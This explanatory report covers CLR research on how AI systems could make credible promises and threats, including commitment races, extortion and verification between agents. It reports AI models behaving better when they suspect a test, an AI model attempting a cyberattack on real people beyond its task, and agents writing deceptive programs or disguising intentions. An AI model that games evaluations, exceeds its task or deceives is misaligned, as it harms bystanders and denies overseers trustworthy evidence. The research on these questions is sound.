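# Anni Leskelä's research on AI commitment and the Center on Long-Term Risk's work on conflict between AI systems

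## Why did the Center on Long-Term Risk study commitment between AI systems?

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) is a British research charity that works on the worst outcomes advanced artificial intelligence could cause. It began in July 2013 as the Foundational Research Institute and took its present name in March 2020, according to the EA Forum's *Center on Long-Term Risk* entry. For most of that time it was a project of the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF). CLR says in *About us* that its main ethical aim is to reduce involuntary suffering, because it believes that even large amounts of happiness cannot easily outweigh extreme suffering. This is why it is interested in s-risks, which it defines in an introduction, quoting David Althaus and Lukas Gloor, as "risks of events that bring about suffering in cosmically significant amounts".

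In December 2020 Anni Leskelä, a researcher at CLR, published *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*. The post is about transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI powerful enough to change the long-run course of civilization. It deals with multipolar scenarios, in which there are several powerful AI systems and none can dominate the others. Leskelä asks how such systems could make promises and threats that the others believe. Conflict connects this question to CLR's concern with suffering.

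### From suffering to conflict

A year before Leskelä's post, the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) had published a research agenda on cooperation and conflict between AI systems. According to the agenda's preface, which EAF quoted in its plans for 2020, s-risks might come about through malevolence, by accident or in the course of conflict. EAF believed that those from conflict were among the most important, tractable and neglected. Threats against altruistic values by powerful AI agents, or by people with AI assistance, "may be among the largest sources of expected suffering". Expected suffering is the amount of suffering weighted by its probability, so an unlikely event can account for most of the total if it is bad enough.

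An AI system that is indifferent to people has no particular reason to make anyone suffer, but the concern seems to be that making threats could give it a reason to do so on purpose. A threat works by pointing to something the target badly wants to avoid, so if the target cares about preventing suffering, suffering is the obvious thing to threaten. The preface cites the Cold War as a precedent for dangerous strategic threats and adds that the potential damage may grow a great deal with transformative AI. It gives no numerical estimates, and the claim is a judgement about priorities.

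The agenda's primary author was Jesse Clifton, then a doctoral student in statistics whom EAF had hired part-time. It appeared under EAF's name on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, in December 2019, according to that month's *EA Organization Updates*. The version on CLR's website is dated January 2020. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton 2020) uses "cooperation failures" to cover destructive conflict, coercion and long-lasting situations in which individually sensible choices leave everyone worse off. Clifton expects the losses from such failures to grow as the parties become more powerful. Clifton also expects machine intelligence to change the rules of their interactions, because AI systems may differ from people in how well they can commit themselves, modify themselves and model one another.

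After its introduction, the agenda has six parts. The first covers strategy and governance, including how many powerful actors there will be and whether attack or defence will have the advantage. The second covers credibility, and the third covers "peaceful bargaining strategies", including surrogate goals, which are meant to deflect threats and which CLR went on to develop. The last three cover present-day machine learning, the behaviour of people who operate or oversee AI systems, and unsolved problems in the theory of rational choice. EAF called the topics a menu for researchers to choose from and expected to work on only a small portion of them itself.

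### Why rational parties fight

A bargaining failure is an outcome, such as a war or an executed threat, that is worse for every party than some agreement they could have reached. Political scientists have studied the problem closely because war is such a stark example. War destroys lives and resources, so whatever division of the spoils two governments expect from fighting, both would be better off agreeing to that division in advance. In *Rationalist explanations for war*, Fearon (1995) argued that under very broad conditions there is a settlement both sides prefer to war, and that essentially two mechanisms can explain why rational leaders fail to reach it: private information that each side has a motive to misrepresent, and the inability to commit to the terms of a deal.

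In a hypothetical dispute, A and B both want a prize worth 100. War would reduce each side's payoff by 20, and each has a 50% chance of winning, so each expects 0.5 × 100 − 20 = 30 from fighting. Any split that gives A between 30 and 70 is better for both than war.

Suppose first that A has a secret weapon and knows that its chance of winning is 95%. A now expects 0.95 × 100 − 20 = 75 from a war and will not settle for less. B still thinks the odds are even and will concede at most 70. A could announce the weapon, but a weak A would gain from claiming the same, so B has little reason to believe it. No split satisfies both, so they fight.

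The two sides can end up fighting even without the secret. In this version, both sides know all the numbers, and the odds today really are even. But they cannot divide the prize until later, when A's chance of winning will have risen to 95%. A will then accept no less than 75, because it could get that much by fighting. B can therefore expect at most 25 if it waits, but 30 if it fights today, so it attacks.

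To prevent this, A could promise to leave B 40, which would give A 60, twice what it expects from a war now. But both know that once A is stronger, it could expect 75 by breaking the promise, so B can't rely on it. In general, B has reason to attack early rather than wait if the coming change in A's odds of winning, multiplied by the value of the prize, exceeds the two sides' combined costs of war. Here the change is worth 0.45 × 100 = 45, which exceeds the combined costs of 40.

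In the second case, the problem is that A has no way to bind itself. Neither side is mistaken about anything, so better information or reasoning would not help them. One therefore cannot assume that very intelligent AI systems would automatically avoid such wars.

Fearon also considered the explanation that the parties cannot divide the stakes. Clifton sets this aside with an argument from the political scientist Robert Powell. Two countries that cannot split a territory can still draw lots for it, with odds that match their chances in a war; Clifton imagines a war simulator that both trust. In the example with even odds, a coin toss is worth 50 to each side, against 30 for fighting. But the loser of the toss gets nothing and could still expect 30 from a war. Powell (2006) concluded that indivisible stakes are really a commitment problem. That leaves the two explanations on which research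 on war has concentrated, according to Powell's *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*.

Leskelä relies on the same literature. She writes that, according to standard theories of international relations, nations cannot avoid conflict indefinitely, mainly because they have no reliable way to commit to peaceful agreements, even when they would prefer them. She thinks several AI systems could be in much the same position if none had a decisive advantage and no outside law bound them all. They might avoid this problem if they could make commitments far better than governments can.

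### When is a threat believable?

Clifton defines credibility as whether an agent has reason to expect another agent to keep its word. It matters for promises, as with A and B, and equally for threats.

Clifton illustrates the point with a game of at most three moves. Threatener decides whether to make a threat. If it does, Target either gives in or refuses. If Target refuses, Threatener decides whether to carry out the threat. Clifton gives payoffs for a closely related version of the game, which are also useful here. When Target gives in, it loses 5 and Threatener gains 5. When Threatener carries out the threat, Target loses 10 and Threatener itself loses 2. If Threatener backs down, we can assume both get 0.

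A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can gain by changing strategy alone. This game has a Nash equilibrium in which Threatener plans to punish any refusal and Target gives in, but it holds only because Target never refuses, so Threatener never has to carry out the punishment. Game theorists therefore often use a stricter standard, subgame perfect equilibrium, which requires the strategies to form a Nash equilibrium from every point in the game onwards, including points the players never reach.

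The stricter standard rules out the threat, as working backward from the last move shows. Once Target has refused, carrying out the threat lowers Threatener's payoff by 2 and cannot undo the refusal, so Threatener backs down. Target foresees this and refuses, so Threatener has nothing to gain from making the threat. Rational agents who meet only once therefore never carry out threats.

If that conclusion held generally, CLR would have had much less to worry about. Clifton gives three ways in which threats can become credible after all:

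- **Repetition.** An agent that interacts with others again and again can build a reputation by making good on what it says. The 2 it loses by executing one threat may be a sound investment if later targets give in.
- **Humanlike bargaining habits.** In the Ultimatum Game one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other rejects the proposal, both get nothing. People typically reject unfair offers although it costs them money, which Clifton treats as equivalent to carrying out the threat in the game above. AI systems with people in the loop might behave in the same way, as might systems that pick up humanlike rules of thumb when they train alongside other agents.
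- **Commitment devices.** Threatener can convince Target that it has removed the option of backing down, or has made that option costly. With the numbers above, any penalty for backing down larger than 2 is enough. Target then has to choose between losing 5 and losing 10, and gives in.

A commitment device, such as a penalty for breaking its word, would have allowed A to make B a believable promise, but the same kind of device allows Threatener to extort. CLR therefore had two reasons to find out what AI systems will be able to commit to, because this ability could help prevent wars like the one between A and B but could also enable extortion.

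### From the agenda's questions to Leskelä's post

The agenda has a short section on "commitment capabilities". It starts from the possibility that TAI systems will be fairly transparent to one another and able to modify themselves or build sophisticated commitment devices, and it asks how plausible changes in the ability to commit would affect the risk of cooperation failures. Three narrower questions follow:

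1. In what ways does AI make credibility harder to achieve? AI systems lack the signals that evolution gave to people, such as visible anger.
2. How might interpretability develop, that is, the degree to which others can understand a system's inner workings, and how would this affect the tendency to make commitments? Clifton wonders whether agents that are becoming opaque to their overseers would hurry to commit themselves while the overseers can still check.
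3. If an AI system learns by imitating people, can those people make credible commitments on its behalf?

Leskelä argues that humans could turn out to be much better at credibility and honesty than AI systems that different developers have trained by different methods, because humans share an evolutionary history and have strong adaptations for social coordination. She credits the point to conversations in 2019 with the AI researcher Richard Ngo.

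Leskelä gives even more attention to interpretability, but she is mostly concerned with whether AI systems can understand each other, while Clifton's example is about human overseers. In his example, an opportunity disappears as systems become more opaque. Leskelä instead describes a path on which the first powerful systems are bad at making commitments because their workings are as messy as a brain's, and their successors are good at it because they have rebuilt themselves to be easier to understand. Both could happen, since a system might become clearer to other AI systems while becoming less clear to people.

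Leskelä does not raise the question about imitation in her post, *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*. In a footnote to the version on CLR's own site, she also largely sets aside commitments from AI systems to humans. She concentrates on whether credible commitments are feasible at all, and goes through possible approaches, from mutually readable source code to automatic retaliation. She leaves most of the larger question of how commitment affects risk to "forthcoming work".

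Other parts of the agenda also overlap with her post. Clifton uses the phrase "commitment ability", which became Leskelä's central term, and asks what the main drawbacks of increasing it would be. Clifton also notes that the law does not usually let a threatener arrange to be locked up for failing to carry out a threat. Leskelä makes a similar point about a kidnapper, who could hardly hire a lawyer to draw up an enforceable contract to kill the hostages. Her post does not mention the agenda, so the claim that she was answering its questions is an inference from this overlap and from what is known of the circumstances.

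Leskelä's acknowledgements thank first Clifton, then her colleagues at CLR, and also the attendees of "CLR's 2019 S-risk workshop", which she says inspired many of the initial ideas. The Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) held two S-risk research workshops that year, one in Berlin in March and one near London in November, and she does not specify which she means. Either would connect her post to the agenda, since EAF reported that its 2019 workshops helped it develop the agenda. The November workshop has the closer connection, because EAF's *S-risk Research Workshop* page lists progress on the agenda first among the meeting's aims and recommends that participants at least skim the latest draft. A year later, the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Plans for 2021 & Review of 2020* listed Leskelä's post among the organisation's public research for 2020 and said that a major theme that year had been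 how AI developers could coordinate to reduce the risk of bargaining failure.

Leskelä says surprisingly little about suffering in the post, given where it came from. The word "s-risk" appears only in the name of the workshop. Her argument is about lost value, including the direct losses from conflict, the resources rivals put into arms races, and the trade that never happens because nobody can rely on a contract. She comes nearest to CLR's concern in a remark about futures in which some AI systems share human goals and others do so less. In the version on CLR's site, she warns that the outcome there "can be disastrous" without stable peaceful agreements. In the LessWrong version, she says more mildly that such agreements might avert some of the worst cases. Clifton's introduction also describes catastrophic failures of cooperation in terms that a reader with no special concern for s-risks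 could accept. CLR gave commitment priority because of its ethics, but readers can accept the case for studying it without sharing those ethics.

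## How could AI systems make commitments that others believe?

Leskelä defines commitment ability as an agent's ability to make others' model of its future behaviour match its own model of itself or its real intentions. The model can include probabilities and conditions, so it could describe an agent that will probably retaliate if attacked and will otherwise keep the peace. People usually use "commitment" more narrowly, to mean limiting your own options where others can see it. She calls this a commitment mechanism. Her example comes from the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel can no longer swerve, so the other driver must swerve to avoid a crash.

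Under her definition, an agent could have high commitment ability without binding itself to anything, as long as others can read it accurately. That would not have been enough in the earlier war example, where A had good reason to break its promise to B once it was stronger. If B could read A's intentions perfectly, it would only become more certain that A would break the promise. To prevent the war, A would need to be transparent and able to adopt an intention that would survive the change in its incentives.

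Leskelä notes that an agent could satisfy the definition by describing its intentions truthfully while leaving out something it knows about the world, or a process it started earlier that now runs without it. But she thinks requiring agents to hide nothing relevant would be impossibly strict, since even tiny differences in what two agents believe could matter.

She looks for three properties in an approach to commitment, and thinks that none of her candidates obviously has all of them:

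- **Range.** It should work for many kinds of contract. Lending an expensive camera to a sibling is fairly safe because the two of you will keep meeting, but that does not help you lend it to a stranger.
- **Independence from particular architectures.** It should not depend on one way of building AI, unless AI development seems likely to go that way.
- **Cost.** It should be cheap compared with what the agents could otherwise do with the same resources.

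### Programs that read each other

Early writers on AI safety often assumed that advanced AI would rest on elegant general principles, and that equally intelligent systems could therefore check each other's source code. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz introduced program equilibrium, which shows what such checks could achieve. It is a Nash equilibrium of a game in which each player submits a program that can read the other programs.

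The standard illustration is the Prisoner's Dilemma. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which two players get 2 each if both cooperate and 0 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other loses 1. Each player therefore gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and get 0.

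Now suppose each player submits a program instead of choosing a move. A program called CliqueBot cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. If both players submit CliqueBot, they get 2 each. A player who submits anything else will face defection and get at most 0, so neither has a reason to switch. The other side can read the program, and its owner cannot change it after the game begins. A lacked both of these advantages in the war example. But two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, so reading code makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it.

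CliqueBot is fragile because it defects against a program that behaves identically but has different variable names. A more robust program, DupocBot, looks for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and defects if it finds none within a set length. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, implies that two DupocBots will both find a proof if the length limit is high enough, even though each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. No opponent can exploit DupocBot, as long as its proof system proves only true statements.

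Leskelä doubts that AI systems will be this readable. When she wrote, progress came mostly from reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) in ever larger environments, and less from a better understanding of intelligence. If the same methods produce TAI, the first systems could be too messy for others to read. Even if their successors rebuilt themselves to be clearer, an agent could secretly change something in its environment before letting anyone inspect its workings. A more capable agent might also be able to hide its intentions from a less capable one.

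Leskelä considers whether an agent could have separate modules for different situations, each small enough for others to understand. But she thinks an effective agent's reasoning is unlikely to divide so neatly, and that the agent could use trustworthy modules for underhand purposes. More generally, even if others can interpret an agent's decisions, they may not be able to predict what it will do in a particular negotiation.

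### What language models can do with code

One way around a neural network's opacity is for the network to write a short program that acts on its behalf. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested whether language models can read and write such programs. They gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the code had no comments or informative class names, and 84% of the time when meaningless strings replaced all the names. Models did worse on programs that involved chance.

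They then had agents based on Kimi K2, a Chinese language model, write programs to play against each other. Each program could read its opponent's code, and the agents could rewrite their programs after each of ten rounds. Some agents were told to maximise their payoff honestly, some to deceive where it helped, and some just to maximise their payoff. The deceptive agents wrote programs that seemed designed to mislead whoever read them, but did not do much better than their opponents. In a simulation of which types would spread, either the honest or the deceptive type could take over and stay dominant in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The plain payoff maximisers won in a more complex game about collecting coins.

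This is encouraging for the idea that AI systems could use readable programs as commitments, and models have improved a lot since. But the rules of the game ensured that the submitted program made the moves. In the real world, an AI system would have to show that it could not override or replace its program. The programs also read their opponents' code less after the first round, as the agents came to rely on the history of play. That may work well in repeated games, but a single negotiation with very high stakes has no such history.

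Complete transparency may not be necessary for cooperation. Duclaux and colleagues modelled programs that get only partial information about each other. Each program has a level of caution, which is how probable it must be that its opponent is one it would cooperate with before it cooperates. In a set of eight programs with caution at 80%, every equilibrium was mutual defection when the information removed 47% of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity. At 48%, full cooperation became possible and every simulated population reached it. With caution at 100%, only full transparency was enough for cooperation. The single sharp threshold depends on an assumption about an unsolved problem in logic, but cooperation also appears at high transparency under the opposite assumption.

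They also proved a result that supports Leskelä's worry about disguise. If both players can always change what their programs do without changing what the other side observes, the outcomes are the same as if the programs could not read each other at all. Information about another agent, however much there is, therefore helps only if it would reveal a betrayal.

### Could agents test each other in simulations?

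A reader of *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* suggested that two AI systems could exchange code, and each could run a copy of the other in invented situations, such as one where the copy has a chance to betray it. The systems might then not need to understand each other's workings. This would work for messy neural networks as well as elegant ones, so it would depend little on the systems' architecture.

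However, the copy may realise it is being tested. An agent that behaves well only when it suspects it is being tested would pass the test and then betray its partner. Duclaux and colleagues also argue that tests can deter betrayal only if an agent cannot tell them apart from real interactions.

Current models often suspect they are being tested. In 96% of runs in a pre-release test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being tested, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings. A model could consider the possibility and still behave as usual, so this figure alone does not show that the tests are uninformative.

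Some evidence suggests that AI models behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempts models to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% against 53%). This was a quick experiment in one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts contained signs that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. Cheema complains that Anthropic hardly estimates the size or direction of this effect.

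Bad behaviour in a simulation can still be informative. During an AISI evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attempted a cyberattack on real people unconnected to its task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulations and found that the model often gave invalid reasons for believing its targets were simulated. Because an agent that makes this mistake could do in reality what it would do in a test, they recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model says it is in a simulation. If two AI systems test each other this way, a betrayal in the simulation would be a good reason not to make a deal, but good behaviour would be a much weaker reason to trust.

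Another reader of Leskelä's post thought that advanced AI systems might find it easier to scrutinise a neural network than to disguise intentions in one. An agent could then bind itself in advance, perhaps through a blockchain, to using a network that others had checked, so that it could not swap in a different one later. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) finds that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, which gives some reason for doubt. But the monitors it describes mostly review what a system does and the reasoning it writes down. An AI system with full access to another's network could also examine its internal activity, including for signs that it suspects a test. Anthropic already did this in the audit that cheema discusses. It is still an open question whether inspection will prove easier than disguise, and Leskelä treats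 that question as fundamental.

### An arbitrator that verifies but does not punish

Even if agents of similar ability cannot tell whether the others intend to keep an agreement, a far more capable system might be able to. Leskelä imagines such a system serving as an arbitrator that would tell the parties what it finds. It would have no power to punish anyone, which might make it more acceptable to agents that disagree about what the rules should be. Several agents could build it together, so that none could secretly bias it. AI developers might set it up in advance, or an AI system that others already trust might offer the service in return for resources.

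It is unclear how much more capable the arbitrator would have to be. Leskelä notes that people still cannot properly explain the behaviour of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons. A reader replied that researchers know how the worm's neurons connect but lack the equivalent of a neural network's weights, the numbers that set the strength of each connection. An arbitrator inspecting an AI system could have both the connections and the weights, so the comparison may be too pessimistic. Leskelä expects the arbitrator would also have to rely on an agent's history and small inconsistencies in its behaviour.

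The main drawback she sees is that the arbitrator would be expensive. In the war example, fighting would cost the two sides 40 in total, so they would pay at most that much for an arbitrator that prevented the war. The arbitrator would also have to keep growing to stay ahead of the agents it judges. She thinks the agents might be able to afford it if they needed it only during an unstable early period, after which most of the valuable agreements would be in place.

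One reader asked whether this amounts to creating a singleton, a single system that dominates all the others. Leskelä says that a central power able to punish would end the multipolar scenario, so she limits the arbitrator to verification. That restricts its intended role, but the proposal still requires it to be far more capable than any other agent. The other agents would have to be confident that it had no goals of its own. They could hardly check this by reading it if they cannot even read each other, so their confidence would have to come from having built it together.

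Some recent experiments give language models a trusted outside party from the start. Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, let models propose contracts, or mediators whose plan of action everyone knows in advance. They found that both work particularly well among capable models, according to the summary in *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026). In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), agents write their own contracts, partly so that an outside authority can know what they agreed to. Such experiments can show whether models use binding agreements well, but not how AI systems would make agreements binding without an outside authority, which is the situation that concerns Leskelä.

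### Trust through intermediaries

A less demanding alternative could build on existing trust between some agents. In Leskelä's example, A and B trust each other because they share many modules, and B and C trust each other because they share a history. A and C are too different to trust each other directly, but they can verify an agreement through B.

B may want payment for this. Leskelä mentions two ways to work out a fair division, the Shapley value and the Myerson value. The Shapley value gives each player the average amount it adds when the players join a group one at a time, taken over all possible orders. If a deal between A and C is worth 12 and everyone can trust everyone, whichever of A and C joins later completes the deal and adds the full 12. Each of them joins later in half of the orders, so each gets 6 and B gets nothing.

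The Myerson value applies the same calculation but counts a deal only if a chain of trust connects the parties. A and C now earn nothing without B, so whichever of the three arrives last adds the whole 12. Each is last in a third of the orders, so each gets 4.

If a fourth agent, D, could also connect A and C, B would lose most of its payment:

| Links of trust | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
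| Everyone trusts everyone | 6 | 0 | 6 | – |
| A–B and B–C | 4 | 4 | 4 | – |
| A–B, B–C, A–D and D–C | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 |

The payments give agents a reason to become intermediaries. They also give an agent in B's position a reason to prevent A and C from finding another way to trust each other.

Leskelä assumes that trust largely carries over from one link to the next, which could become a problem over long chains. If each link is 90% reliable and the links fail independently, a chain of two is 81% reliable and a chain of five only 59%. She calls the approach a rough sketch and thinks its connection to plausible scenarios is "shaky", because it depends on which links of trust happen to exist. Human developers might be able to create some of these links on purpose.

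### Automatic devices and delegates

An agent can also commit by setting up something simple that others can understand, instead of relying on its own complicated mind. Leskelä mentions Soviet nuclear control systems that could apparently trigger retaliation from sensor readings with very little human involvement. Similarly, companies make irreversible investments, and armies mobilise troops that would be too expensive to recall.

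Such devices don't require anyone to read a neural network, but a simple trigger cannot represent most interesting contracts or adapt to surprises. Unusual weather, for example, has contributed to mistaken near-launches of nuclear weapons. The intelligent agent that built the device may also have left itself a way to cheat. Leskelä thinks simple devices suit destructive threats better than complex trade agreements.

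Strategic delegation, in which a principal appoints someone with different incentives to act on its behalf, is more flexible. Suppose a company would earn 10 a year without competition, 5 if it shared the market with a rival, and 2 in a price war. If a rival entered, the owner would prefer to share, so a threat to start a price war is not credible. But the owner could hire a manager whose pay depends only on keeping the rival out. The manager would start a price war, so the rival stays away and the owner earns 10.

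This works only if the rival can see the manager's incentives and knows that the owner cannot secretly change them. An AI system that delegates to another faces the same difficulty, and the delegate may be as opaque as its principal. Leskelä suggests training a delegate for a single negotiation while the other side watches. But carrying out the agreement afterwards would probably take a more general and less transparent agent. CLR later returned to delegation in its work on safe Pareto improvements.

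### Repetition and reputation

Reputation can make both promises and threats credible, but Leskelä thinks it is unreliable when the stakes rise over time. Almost any agent would be honest while the stakes are low, even one that plans to cheat once they are high enough. Also, if the winner of a large conflict could eliminate the others, it would have no future partners whose trust it would need.

A reader of *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* objected that this problem would correct itself. If honesty about small things is poor evidence, fewer dishonest agents will bother with it, which makes it better evidence. Suppose half of all agents are truly honest. If every dishonest agent is also honest about small things, a good record leaves the chance that an agent is truly honest at 50%. If only half of the dishonest agents are, a good record raises the chance to 67%. But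 dishonest agents will stop pretending only if it requires some sacrifice. If small acts of honesty require almost none, all of them can keep it up, and Leskelä's worry remains.

The same reader added that agents could arrange in their early interactions to settle important matters through many small decisions rather than a few large ones. This is probably the better answer, because it would keep the stakes of each decision low enough for reputation to matter. It would not help with decisions that the agents cannot divide.

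An agent might also keep its commitments because it values doing so, or because it follows a theory of rational choice that requires it. Others would still need evidence of this, which might come from the agent's history.

### Why commitment would be easier for some pairs than for others

Leskelä concludes that every approach has potentially serious drawbacks, although each could succeed in some plausible scenarios. Agents could combine several approaches to offset their weaknesses, but this would help less where the main weakness is the amount of resources required. Much would depend on whether cooperation is valuable enough to justify a large collective effort.

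Leskelä expects AI systems to differ in their ability to commit, forming an "n-dimensional mess of gradients in commitment ability" in which credibility depends on how similar two agents' architectures are, how far apart they are, what they have done in the past and what they value. Two copies of the same model might reach an agreement easily, while either of them might need an intermediary, or an expensive arbitrator, to reach the same agreement with a system from another developer.

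## Do credible commitments prevent conflict or make it worse?

The devices that could make one AI system's promise to another believable could also help it extort the other, but Leskelä gives a reason to hope that AI systems will be able to make promises credible more easily than threats.

### Are threats harder to make credible than promises?

In many of the approaches Leskelä considers, the other party has to help with verification before it can believe a commitment, for example by reading code or contributing to the cost of an arbitrator. A trading partner has good reason to do this, but a target of extortion would often rather not know whether the threat is credible. Leskelä therefore thinks it is "much more feasible" to make cooperative commitments than to extort. She compares the extorter to a kidnapper who cannot get an enforceable contract.

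The comparison supports a slightly different point, that the kidnapper has no contract because lawyers and courts refuse to help, whatever the hostages' families do. AI systems might have something similar. Leskelä suggests in a footnote that an arbitrator could follow some minimal rules against aggression, so that nobody could use it for extortion. She expects this to benefit participants on average, because extortion destroys value. But the arbitrator would have to distinguish extortion from legitimate deterrence, such as a threat to retaliate against an attack. Its refusal to help also might not prevent extortion, since kidnappers collect ransoms without contracts.

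Some threats also require little cooperation from the target. A threatener can build a reputation by punishing others, and the target may learn of it whether it wants to or not. Leskelä herself makes an exception for simple automatic devices, although the target still has to know that the device exists. She notes that the Soviet Union hardly mentioned its automatic retaliation system to outsiders, which made it less useful as a deterrent. Transparency between trading partners can also expose them to threats, since an AI system that reads another's code to check a promise may find a threat there too.

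Whether the target has reason to look depends on timing. A threatener has little reason to make a threat it expects the target to ignore. But once the threatener has committed to carrying out the threat, a target that ignores it may be punished. In Clifton's threat game, the target loses 5 by giving in and 10 if the threat is carried out, so by then it would be better off knowing. A policy of never looking protects the target only if threateners believe it will stick to it, so the policy is itself a commitment.

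A threat can also work when the target doubts it will be carried out. With those numbers, the target does better by giving in whenever it thinks the chance of punishment is above 50%. If it would lose 100 from the punishment instead of 10, a chance above 5% is enough. Promises can also work when only partly credible, but a more generous promise requires the promiser to give up more if it succeeds. A successful threat never has to be carried out, so the threatener may be tempted to make it enormous.

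In another footnote, Leskelä grants that a threatener could commit itself internally whether or not the target listens. She rightly calls this unwise, because the threatener gains nothing from a threat the target never hears about and may be harmed by carrying it out. However, a threatener could wrongly expect the target to listen. CLR worries about executed threats, and this mistake could lead to one.

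Leskelä's asymmetry is most plausible for elaborate commitments between agents that cannot easily interpret each other, and least plausible for simple threats of massive destruction.

### When both sides commit

Commitments can also lead to disaster when neither party sets out to extort the other. Suppose A and B want the same resource, and each can commit to a hard demand, backed by a promise to fight if the other refuses. The payoffs have the structure of the game of chicken:

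| | B does not commit | B commits |
|---|---|---|
| **A does not commit** | A 5, B 5 | A 2, B 8 |
| **A commits** | A 8, B 2 | A −10, B −10 |

Each side wants to commit if the other will not, and to hold back if the other will. In two equilibria, exactly one side commits, and each side prefers to be the one that does. In a third, mixed equilibrium, each side commits with probability 0.2. A then expects 0.8 × 8 − 0.2 × 10 = 4.4 from committing and 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 2 = 4.4 from holding back. The same holds for B, so neither can gain by changing its strategy. Both commit 4% of the time, and these disasters help to pull each side's expected payoff below the 5 it would get if neither committed.

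Clifton proposes "careful commitments" as a remedy. Each side commits to fight only if the other refuses a particular split, instead of committing to a hard demand. Any split of 10 that gives A between 4.4 and 5.6 is better for both than the mixed equilibrium. Clifton acknowledges that the game's three equilibria complicate this comparison. An agent confident that its rival would back down would expect 8 and have no interest in these splits.

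The two sides also have to choose the same split. If A insists on 5.4 and B on 5.2, their demands add up to 10.6 out of 10, and both get −10 even though each demand was fairly modest. Clifton suggests that they could use a bargaining solution, a formula for choosing a split, but warns that this fails if they use different formulas or estimate the payoffs slightly differently.

Two well-known formulas for dividing the gains from a deal can give very different results. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope to get. Suppose A and B are dividing 100 units of computing power, each worth 1 to whoever uses it, and both get nothing without a deal. A can use all 100 units, but B can use at most 50. The Nash solution gives them 50 each. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives A about 67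 and B about 33, which is two-thirds of the most each could use. If A commits to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution and B to the Nash solution, their demands add up to about 117 units.

Both formulas have serious defenders, so A and B would not necessarily choose the same one even if they were more intelligent. Clifton suggests they could commit to a more flexible procedure, such as taking turns to make offers. That should handle small disagreements better, but A and B would still have to agree on the procedure.

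### Commitment races

A and B could avoid many of these clashes by taking time to learn about each other before committing, but each gains by committing first. Kokotajlo (2019) described this danger for AI systems in *The Commitment Races problem* and traced the idea to discussions in 2016 and, in a later edit, to 2009.

The argument concerns agents that choose actions only for their expected consequences. Kokotajlo calls them bullies because they will threaten anyone they expect to give in without retaliating. He also calls them cowards because they give in to a credible threat, however unfair, if resisting would leave them worse off. Whoever commits first can therefore largely control what the other does. In the example above, the first to commit gets 8 and the second gets 2.

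Committing "first" here means committing before learning what the other agent has committed to, regardless of which agent acts earlier. This can give an agent the advantage, and two agents can both do it. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that think briefly about game theory and then modify themselves to punish bullies heavily. One considers it bullying to demand more than the Nash solution, while the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution as its threshold. They meet many years later and end up in all-out war.

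Kokotajlo argues that even such intelligent systems may fail to foresee this, because the race pushes them to commit before they have thought enough, when they may be less wise than they will be later. Another objection is that people rarely fight over such threats. Part of his reply is that people are bad at committing. As a toddler, a friend of his used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. She could not bind herself to do it, but an AI system might be able to bind itself just by altering its code.

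Leskelä's doubts apply here, since an AI system gains an advantage from altering its code only if its rivals can see the change and believe it. If verification is difficult, the system gains less by committing first. But slow verification also gives both sides more time to commit without knowing what the other has done.

Two AI systems could each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a contested resource before discovering that their demands add up to 120%, because each needs time to verify what the other has done. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives this example in its 2026 agenda on safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how agents bargain that leave all of them at least as well off, whatever their original strategies.

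It seems they could avoid this by making the demands revocable, so that each asks for 60% unless it finds that the other has made an incompatible commitment. According to the agenda, they might refuse because if B can see that A will back down whenever their demands clash, B has an incentive to demand more. In the game of chicken above, a player that always revokes its commitment when the other has committed lets the other commit and take the 8. Each may therefore prefer an unconditional commitment, even though both would be safer if neither made one.

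A mandatory delay before commitments become binding might help, because each side could see the other's commitment and reconsider. But someone would have to enforce the delay, and the parties might race over what to do when it ends.

A more optimistic post, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), argued that a superintelligent AI could resist this pressure by committing before it simulated the other side. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw, but still thought the proposal might stop a small overlap between two demands from turning into a disaster. That would be useful, but it assumes the race has already happened and the demands are not far apart.

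### Would more capable AI systems avoid conflict?

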